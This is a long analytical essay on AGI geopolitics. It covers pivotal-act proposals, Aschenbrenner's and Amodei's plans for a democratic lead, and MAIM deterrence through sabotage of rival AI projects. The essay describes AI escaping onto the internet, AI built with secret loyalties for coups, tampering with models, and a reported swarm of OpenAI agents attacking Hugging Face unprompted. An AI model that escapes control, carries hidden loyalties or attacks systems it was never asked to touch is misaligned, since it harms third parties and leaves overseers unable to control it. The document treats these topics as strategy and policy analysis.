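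New technology can also change which side has the advantage, as when firearms made armoured knights vulnerable. A defender who happened to be safe when the first AIs capable of advanced science appeared might therefore have only a few months before the next generation discovered a technology that threatened it.

One of Tyre's readers objected that this argument would have predicted an easy Russian victory over Ukraine. Russia had many ways to attack and still did not win. Weapons that strongly favour the attacker seem to be rare, and with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, they usually give an advantage in only one part of a war. German submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but even complete success at sea would not have won the war. If only one breach in ten were decisive in the example of the 20 methods, the attacker's chance of finding a decisive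 breach would be about 10% instead of 64%.

Tyre is unsure what to make of this. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take over a country or its wealth rather than destroy it, and points out that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that had been its aim. Another possibility is that the historical record is a biased sample, because when one side has an overwhelming advantage, there may be no war long enough to be remembered.

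His point about motives supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Herd's. An AI that nobody controls might have no use for the people or the property it destroyed, but most human rulers would want something left to rule. Herd does allow for a controller ruthless enough to wreck civilisation and start a new one. Such people may exist, but the danger from them depends on how many people control AGI, so a world with a few obedient AIs controlled by governments may have more time than Tyre's argument suggests. Determining whether the attacker would have the advantage requires military and technical evidence as well as the argument from adverse selection.

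### What it costs to plan an attack

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), he examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction. Its second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets the others carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch agrees with both premises, except that he would say "the world", rather than the first group, lets the others carry on. He rejects the conclusion. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held it, though he said that the successful AI companies of the time did not.

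Critch's main complaint is that people judge the act and overlook the effects of planning it for years. A company with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to sabotage or threaten everyone else in the industry. These employees will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the company grows and they no longer all know each other, they will also start to wonder which colleagues might turn against the plan. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence. In his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the head of such a company would also have reason to be nervous, because employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

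Rivals would eventually hear of the plan, if only because people change jobs. They would then worry about their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks, partly to carry out a pivotal act of their own first.

The same fear could lead a government to attack. Suppose a government that is behind gets 10 if the leader never uses AGI against it, 0 if the leader does, and on average 6 if it sabotages the leader's project beforehand. If r is its estimate of the chance that the leader will act, waiting is worth 10(1 − r), so it does better to attack once r is above 40%. A widespread belief that the first holder of AGI is bound to attempt a pivotal act, as Herd predicts, might be enough to push r past that threshold, even if the leader has not yet decided what to do.

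Herd's plan to share the benefits would reduce this danger. If the government expected a share worth 5 after the leader's act, it would wait until r passed 80%. But if it thought the leader had only an even chance of keeping the promise, the threshold would fall to about 53%. In a comment on rivalry with China, Herd says that hostile American intentions would leave foreign powers little choice but to race, and that any call to race should come with a commitment to share the gains with the world.

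Critch's alternative starts before anyone has AGI. A company developing AGI will probably create other surprising capabilities along the way, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders could then help bring in lawful controls, so the company would not have to impose controls by force at the last minute. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly. Devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics without the wider damage of explosives. But he opposes AI developers planning to build and use such devices themselves.

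In the second essay, which replies directly to *AGI Ruin*, Critch calls this kind of collective change a pivotal process. His simplified example is an "immune system" for AI, consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running an out-of-control AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own territory. Although he does not predict that the process will succeed, he thinks it would be safer because the world would change piece by piece and no single group would alarm everyone else.

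### Whether institutions would listen

Critics of Critch's proposal did not think governments would play their part. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, even though everyone understands what a plague is, the research involves far less money than AI, and scientists have demonstrated alarming results. The reader asked why demonstrations of AI would work any better. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer. He thought it obviously impossible in real life for humanity to develop the emergency shutdown devices Critch wanted, and said he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch managed it. He added that getting gain-of-function research banned should be vastly simpler, so Critch could start with that.

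Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Critch's essay, wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who defend pivotal acts usually imagine a world where they are worried and most institutions aren't. Telling them that stopping dangerous AI is the United Nations' job helps little if they can't make the United Nations care. This reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive acts does harm, but thought his opponents were mainly more pessimistic than he was, rather than making a logical mistake.

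The reader who raised gain-of-function research also said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the drawbacks of depending on everyone else. He thought aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. Most of his case depends on this estimate, but he offered no evidence for it. About a year later, he said he should lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though they had still not banned it and did not look likely to.

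Yudkowsky replied to the second essay that a pivotal process sounds milder only because it is vague. Somebody would have to control the pulse emitters and inspect every computer in the world, and somebody would have to decide what to do to countries that refused. He asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. His objection is a fair challenge to the immune system, which would need something close to a world authority to cover every country. But a country that helps write the rules and runs the emitters on its own soil has less to fear from them than from a foreign company's secret plan, even if the equipment is the same.

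Another commenter distinguished between an approach that is unlikely to cause a disaster itself and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster from any source. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests to protect people from bad ones, and the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for a committee might do no damage itself but lose to a careless one.

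Some readers looked for a middle course. One thought that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a decent group that found itself able to carry one out should do so. He hoped this would not encourage a race, since decent people should be content for other decent people to act first. That seems optimistic, because rivals have to judge from the outside whether a group is decent, and they would fear a group that took an unplanned opportunity about as much as one that had planned to act. Another reader suggested trying to persuade governments first and keeping unilateral action as a backup. He admitted that the backup could easily become the main plan, because the group would have to keep asking whether the time for persuasion had run out.

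Yudkowsky himself later gave more weight to governments. In 2023 he publicly called for an international agreement to stop AGI development, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres operating in breach of it. Herd, commenting on *MIRI's communications strategy*, thinks that how far to go in this direction depends on how hard it is to align AI. Because experts disagree so sharply about that, he would both slow development and work hard on alignment.

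### How other states would see it

Even a successful attack might leave the attacker in a hopeless position. A reader of Critch's first essay asked what a company should do after melting the world's chips. Every government would consider it an enemy and try to destroy it, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the company would need an AI that could defeat every army. It would then have to govern the world itself or get existing governments to do what it wanted. A pivotal act was attractive only because it was supposed to be easier than building an AI with good values, but building one that could do all this safely might be almost as hard.

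The reader who had raised gain-of-function research replied that, for this reason, melting the chips once would not count as a pivotal act, which would have to keep people from making new ones. He mentioned AI propaganda, which might not anger governments, and tiny chip-destroying machines that are very hard to get rid of, but did not claim that either was realistic. The objector answered that propaganda on that scale would amount to taking over governments by other means, and that engineers would find ways to make chips the machines would not recognise.

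A government could defend itself better than a company could, but its rivals would have more reason to see its AGI project as a military threat. Rivals may not be able to tell whether the AI will obey. A disobedient AI could kill everyone, and an obedient one could leave them living permanently under a foreign government's values. Solving the alignment problem would remove the first danger, but it might make the fear of conquest worse, because an obedient AI is a better weapon. People have often risked their lives for their religion or their country's independence, and a promise of prosperity under the winner might not persuade them to give these up.

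Rivals probably won't treat every deployment of AGI as an act of aggression, though some people conclude that they will. Industrialisation gave some countries enormous power over others, and their neighbours did not usually attack them for building factories. A government that used AGI for medicine and industry, and sold the results abroad, would be doing something similar. The comparison is weaker if an intelligence explosion leaves the neighbours only months to catch up. It doesn't apply to a pivotal act that disables foreign data centres, which is an attack by any ordinary standard, whatever the attacker hopes to protect.

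A narrower act might provoke less resistance. The first holder could use its AI only to block the launch of dangerous AI everywhere, including in its own country. Other countries would keep their governments, borders and ways of life. But they would still have to believe that the AI would never do more than this, and an obedient AI would do more as soon as its controller told it to.

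## The case for one coalition holding a lasting lead

A government with a big enough lead in AI might not need to attack anyone. Its rivals would see that they could not catch up and would accept the best terms they could get. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for this course in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence well before China, use part of their lead to work on safety, and then offer China a deal.

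### What Aschenbrenner would do with the lead

Aschenbrenner compares the advantage to the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

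Aschenbrenner thinks China could still win. It can make adequate chips, builds power plants much faster than the United States, and could easily steal the best algorithms from American companies. If the Chinese leadership won, it could police its people with robots that never disobey, find dissenters with near-perfect lie detectors, and stay in power permanently. This worries him partly because he thinks American values are better, but also because he wants a world that can keep experimenting and correcting its mistakes. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. His aim is therefore close to that of people who want a long reflection, although he thinks one side has to win a race first.

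The lead is also supposed to give developers time to work on safety. During an intelligence explosion, they might need to stop for six months to make sure they can still trust their AI, or move much of their computing power from making it more capable to making it safe. A country that was two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. One with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

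Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to provide that time. A government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would realise that a few months' lead might let it dominate everyone else, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect others to do the same. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were more stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. If both had given up all their weapons, the first to rebuild would have had an enormous advantage, and Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness.

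He would therefore make China an offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. The winners would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

*The Project*, a later essay in the series, describes the coalition that would do this. Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts with the companies rather than outright nationalisation. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join a close alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies,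 would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with it.

But China would receive its offer just as it was losing the power to enforce the deal. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes, and a rival that accepts Aschenbrenner's estimate of what a lead is worth has a strong reason to attack before the offer comes. Aschenbrenner recognises the danger. He wants the deal partly to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage, and he expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in the early period, when each side could still disable the other's computing clusters before one of them gained a permanent lead.

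Allies might make the promise more believable if the United States really needed their consent to break it. The Quebec Agreement isn't an encouraging precedent, though. Roosevelt signed it in 1943, and Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946.

### Amodei's coalition and his call to slow down

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition, which he called an "entente", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to a growing group of countries that supported them.

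He has since become much more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says companies must slow how fast they make AI more capable. One reason is that AI has begun to help build its own successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

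His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this.
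3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei still wants the United States to keep its lead, however. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training their own on American models' answers. These restrictions would now also help offset an American slowdown. If the United States slows down by three months and China doesn't, the American lead shrinks unless the restrictions delay China by as much.

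He took the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

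The United States may not have enough of a lead to allow for much delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies delayed by six weeks, they would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Two successive waits of 90 days could use up to six months, which might be all of it. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considers healthy is at least twice what Amodei thinks the United States usually has.

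The American government wants to lead in AI but shows little interest in using that lead to improve safety. President Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the country must not lose its advantage over China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Rendall and colleagues note that his administration has promised to remove regulations it thinks hinder winning. If that remains the policy, a longer American lead would not by itself make AI development more careful.

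Others think Amodei is making the race worse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads its competitors to race, and that the safety practices it encourages them to copy are still far from adequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei would reply that a ban in one country would let other countries take the lead, which is a serious objection unless the ban becomes international.

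### How the lead looks from outside

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. The newspaper did not see the plan as a safety measure.

A Chinese official would have trouble proving the newspaper wrong, whatever its motives. Aschenbrenner's coalition would build missile defences and hunt for hidden weapons to protect itself, but he says the same technology could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces without serious losses. This is the problem Jervis described, in which defensive and offensive preparations look alike. A lead big enough to make the coalition completely safe would leave China dependent on the coalition's goodwill.

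The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter attacks. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why Americans should expect to control AI powerful enough to provide one. His distinction between deterrence and overwhelming advantage is useful, because a democracy could have enough AI to defend itself without being able to disarm everyone else. Aschenbrenner would probably answer that no such balance can last while the technology is changing so fast.

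How people describe a rival also matters. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci points out that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they agreed to limit their missiles. This might make talks easier, but it wouldn't remove the fear that the lead itself causes.

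Supporters of the coalition can back their assurances with incentives, since countries that joined the wider group would receive benefits and lose them if they went back to racing. Amodei's evaluators could tell outsiders whether a company was following its stated practices, but they could not tell Beijing what a future president would order the AI to do. To keep its lead, the coalition would also have to stop leaks, including some that might have shown China that no attack was coming. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

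The best reply is that China may race whatever the democracies do, in which case their restraint would gain them nothing. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet committed to racing, an American attempt to win could push it into doing so.

The leader might also attack to preserve its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the likelier kind of preventive war. Using the lead to work on safety could strengthen this temptation, since every month of caution lets rivals narrow the gap. A coalition that needed every member's consent would probably be slower to attack than a single government.

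But keeping the lead permanently would require more than staying ahead in research. Some country would eventually refuse the offer and start its own project, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce the rules if necessary. If that country did not back down, the coalition would have to disable the country's data centres or give up its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan could then end in the kind of attack that Yudkowsky and Herd have in mind, although the coalition would at least have made an offer first.

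### Who would control the coalition's AI

The case for a lasting lead assumes that the coalition deserves the world's trust. A writer in Current Affairs complains that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to give terrible power to an American military under a reckless president. Even for those who disagree about the president, the problem remains, because the coalition's AI would obey whoever was in charge, and democracies sometimes elect bad leaders.

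Aschenbrenner himself worries about a coup, mainly by the head of an AI company. Someone with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government, and would not need the company's employees to help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. This is one of his main reasons for putting the government in charge. He says the American military could already seize power, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept it in check. By contrast, he says, the boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project, but he suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's senior officials.

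The weak point in this argument is that an obedient robot army would free an elected president from the fear of mutiny, just as Aschenbrenner warns it would free a dictator. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten senior officials, and each has an even chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about one in a thousand. If AI can do the work of eight of them, only two would have to agree, and the chance rises to one in four. Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but AI would still leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

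In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this danger could arise. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people then deploy in the government or the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. A single secret national project would make such shared access harder, even if it protected the technology from spies.

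Legal limits on access might not be enough to prevent abuse. A country could allow only elected leaders to use its most powerful AI, and only for certain purposes. But if a leader ignored the law, the people supposed to stop him would have to do so without the AI's help. The longer the coalition's lead lasts, the more leaders will have the chance to abuse it.

One proposed remedy is to build AI that no individual can command. Universities and constitutional courts work a little like this, because they follow their own norms and can resist a politician's attempt to take them over. Such AI could still cure diseases and produce wealth, but it would refuse to help anyone seize power. Democracies might attract other countries by offering access to those that respected human rights. But they would probably have to build it before an authoritarian rival built an obedient AI, and hurrying would increase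 the risk of losing control. It may also be too late to switch once copies of an obedient AI have spread.

This remedy requires deciding now which norms the AI will defend, though the holding period was supposed to postpone such decisions. A ban on helping with coups requires much less moral agreement than a complete set of values, but someone still has to define a coup and enforce the ban. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed law, according to Freedom Bunker. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off.

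Allies could provide some protection if each had its own copy of the AI. A president who seized power in Washington would then face several governments strong enough to resist him. But each of those governments would also have a leader who might use an obedient AI to seize power at home.

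## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes while one side is pulling ahead, and hopes to make his offer before anyone acts on them. Another proposal assumes that governments will want to attack and would use this as a deterrent. If every government knows that a bid for superintelligence will provoke sabotage, perhaps none will make one.

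*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this idea and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They predict that frightened governments will threaten one another's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend that governments organise these threats to help keep the peace.

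### Why losing control and keeping it both alarm a rival

Suppose the Chinese government learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it may kill everyone. If they keep control, they may become strong enough to disarm China and dictate terms to it. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so its government has no reason to wait and see which one happens. It will try to disable the project while it still can, and the United States would do the same if China were ahead.

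Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that Russia, for example, would not be much reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

Reliable obedience would remove the danger that the Americans lose control of their AI, so MAIM would have to work through the fear of American domination alone. China would still have that fear, but Britain and Japan might not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a racing country's allies to be gravely concerned, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. Allies who trusted both the AI and the government giving it orders would have less reason to object to the project and more reason to object to sabotage. The Americans would also lose a selfish reason to stop.

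Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the prediction into three claims. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney also notes that the claims depend on one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

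In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Delaney and Wildeford also question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough if the leader starts an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI does by itself.

### From spying to strikes on data centres

MAIM includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The lowest rung is espionage, which intelligence agencies already carry out. The next is covert sabotage of a rival's AI project, followed by open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The highest is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts low gives its rival a chance to stop, and a mild measure may be enough. If the rival carries on, each further step shows that the threat is serious.

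Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance, as far as they can, on what would provoke each step. Regular talks would clarify this as the technology changed. Countries would build their data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also accept inspections, which would help a rival tell whether a data centre was part of a bid for dominance or just running a chatbot.

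Perhaps the oddest recommendation is that countries should avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because heavy protection can look like preparation for a bid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the highest level of computer security at AI companies. But a company that a foreign government can easily break into may not be safe from thieves either, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

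Leaving projects vulnerable is attractive because it weakens the motive for the preventive war described earlier, which a declining government starts while it still can. If the rival's AI project stays visible and easy to disable, the declining government can wait, since it will still be able to act next month. It doesn't need to trust the rival, because the project's vulnerability gives it the assurance that a binding promise would have given.

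### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which both sides had a second-strike capability. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to make each other's projects fail while they are still under way, rather than to punish an attack as under MAD. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that they often consider it more stable than deterrence by punishment if the threat is credible.

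Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to the Cold War. They call the sabotage preemption, but by the usual definitions it is mostly prevention, because the targeted country may have no plans to attack anyone. Deterrence does not depend much on whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because a government has less reason to start a project it expects to fail. MAIM is also meant to be more temporary than MAD. Its defenders hope it will hold for some years, until countries can move to an arrangement whose terms they can verify.

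A threat of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence without being certain to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a successful bid at 10, a rough balance with its rivals at 6, and a bid that sabotage defeats at 4. If s is the chance that sabotage defeats the bid, the bid has an expected value of 10(1 − s) + 4s, or 10 − 6s. This is less than 6 when s is above two thirds, so the government would then do better not to bid.

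In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a government loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having an enemy wreck it. In the example, holding back would then be worth 4 instead of 6, so a bid would be worth making if it had any chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a government determined to race. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also doubt that any government facing the response they describe would keep racing whatever the consequences. But the objection shows that a threat alone is not enough. A government that holds back has to keep something that sabotage would take away, such as ordinary AI for medicine and industry, and to know that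 its rivals are holding back too. Delaney thinks China might well offer that assurance. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, but it would find a slowdown by both countries easier to accept.

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, makes a deeper criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM would make first strikes a normal instrument of policy. Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with MAD unhelpful, and add that MAD survived even though reality often strained its assumptions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that MAIM isn't MAD, but it doesn't resolve Mazarr's worry. A government can leave its nuclear threat unused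 for decades if nobody attacks, but under MAIM it has to keep deciding whether a rival's latest research has gone too far.

Relying on AI to carry out the sabotage could also create the kind of first-strike pressure Schelling described, because a rival could escape the threat by disabling that AI first. Both governments would then face the table's choice between waiting and striking again. MAIM is safer if each side can still disable the other's project after losing its own AI, perhaps with ordinary missiles and human hackers.

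### What a rival can see

Threatening sabotage doesn't help if governments can't tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold examines this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits.

Arnold thinks spies would naturally watch chips, data centres and total computing power, and might miss advances in algorithms or in learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A faster breakthrough might be complete before foreign analysts understood its first signs. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. And the spying itself could cause a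 crisis, because an agent who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its results.

A government could therefore miss a real bid, or mistake a national cloud computing scheme for one. Even good intelligence might produce mostly false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in 5% of years, and a government's analysts detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. In 1,000 such years, they would detect 45 bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of their warnings would be right. If the government waited for a second, independent warning of the same quality, about 81% of the confirmed warnings would be right. But it would miss 19% of real bids instead of 10%, and it might not have time to wait.

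Arnold fears that such uncertainty could set off the familiar spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that governments in any race for superintelligence would have the same fears and the same bad information, with or without MAIM. They say MAIM would at least give governments reasons to agree on inspections and on ways of verifying where chips are. A shared escalation ladder and some inspections should help if governments would attack on weak evidence even without MAIM. But if most of them would otherwise hesitate, a doctrine of acting on warnings could cause attacks that would not have happened without it. Delaney's estimates for his first two claims imply about a 42% chance that China would launch seriously damaging attacks, so on his figures hesitation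 is somewhat more likely.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give a government the leverage to demand inspections in the first place. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but that would look more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and let formal inspection grow out of it. This seems possible, though it would probably favour China at first. Arnold judges American laboratories much easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, so the United States would have to guess more than China would. Chinese companies often publish their models, which partly offsets this disadvantage.

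### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes that the activity most worth deterring is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs design the next generation without human help. This would be a plausible route to superintelligence, and he expects it to take months and to be noticeable.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. If the recursion moved quickly, a rival might not recognise it and respond in time. There is also no sharp boundary, because AI already helps researchers and each new model helps them a little more. A government could keep advancing by small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Developers can't easily avoid the line by working on something else, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is likely to be better at AI research too, and engineers can make it more capable after training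 in ways they did not foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence has never needed exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody seems eager to test the limit. Courts also rely on inexact standards such as "reasonable". Where governments still misunderstand one another, one can use a mild act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. Delaney adds that NATO has no precise rule about when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

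These comparisons are helpful up to a point. An attack on a power grid is a distinct act that a government can choose not to order. But private companies do AI research every day, and one could enter the forbidden area before its own government noticed. Vagueness is therefore more dangerous here, because people can cross the line without meaning to.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. But the world would then give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI, and governments that wanted those benefits might refuse the limits.

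### Whether sabotage would stop the project

The RAND critics doubt that conventional weapons could reach enough of a large country's scattered AI sites, and MIRI expects cyberattacks to fall short too. A country's AI hardware varies in type and ownership, so defenders could probably contain an attack before it spread to most machines, shutting some down if necessary. Developers also save versions of a model during training and can go back to one if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

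Abecassis has seen similar results in exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both down. He has not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes brought AI development to a halt, though he admits the sample is small.

Sabotage that only delays a bid might not deter anyone. Suppose a sabotaged bid in the earlier example eventually recovered and was worth 7 instead of 4. Bidding would then be better than holding back, which is worth 6, even if sabotage were certain. MIRI concludes that a government might also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. MAIM would then lose much of the stability that denial was supposed to provide.

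Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate how vulnerable AI projects are to sabotage. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that moving them underground would be difficult. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few weak points where a powerful state could block supply for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from the race.

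Delaney mentions a subtler form of sabotage, in which an attacker might tamper with a model, or only claim to have done so, and leave its owners afraid to use it for anything important. This would be especially effective against obedient AI, since its value to a controller depends on confidence that it will follow orders. A government that suspected a hidden fault would hesitate to give the system command of its weapons, even if the system was sound.

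Delay may also be worth more than MIRI allows. A rival six months behind could use a six-month delay to catch up. Catching up would keep one country from dominating, but the race would continue, and the two sides might then repeat the contest with stronger AI.

### When a strike leads to war

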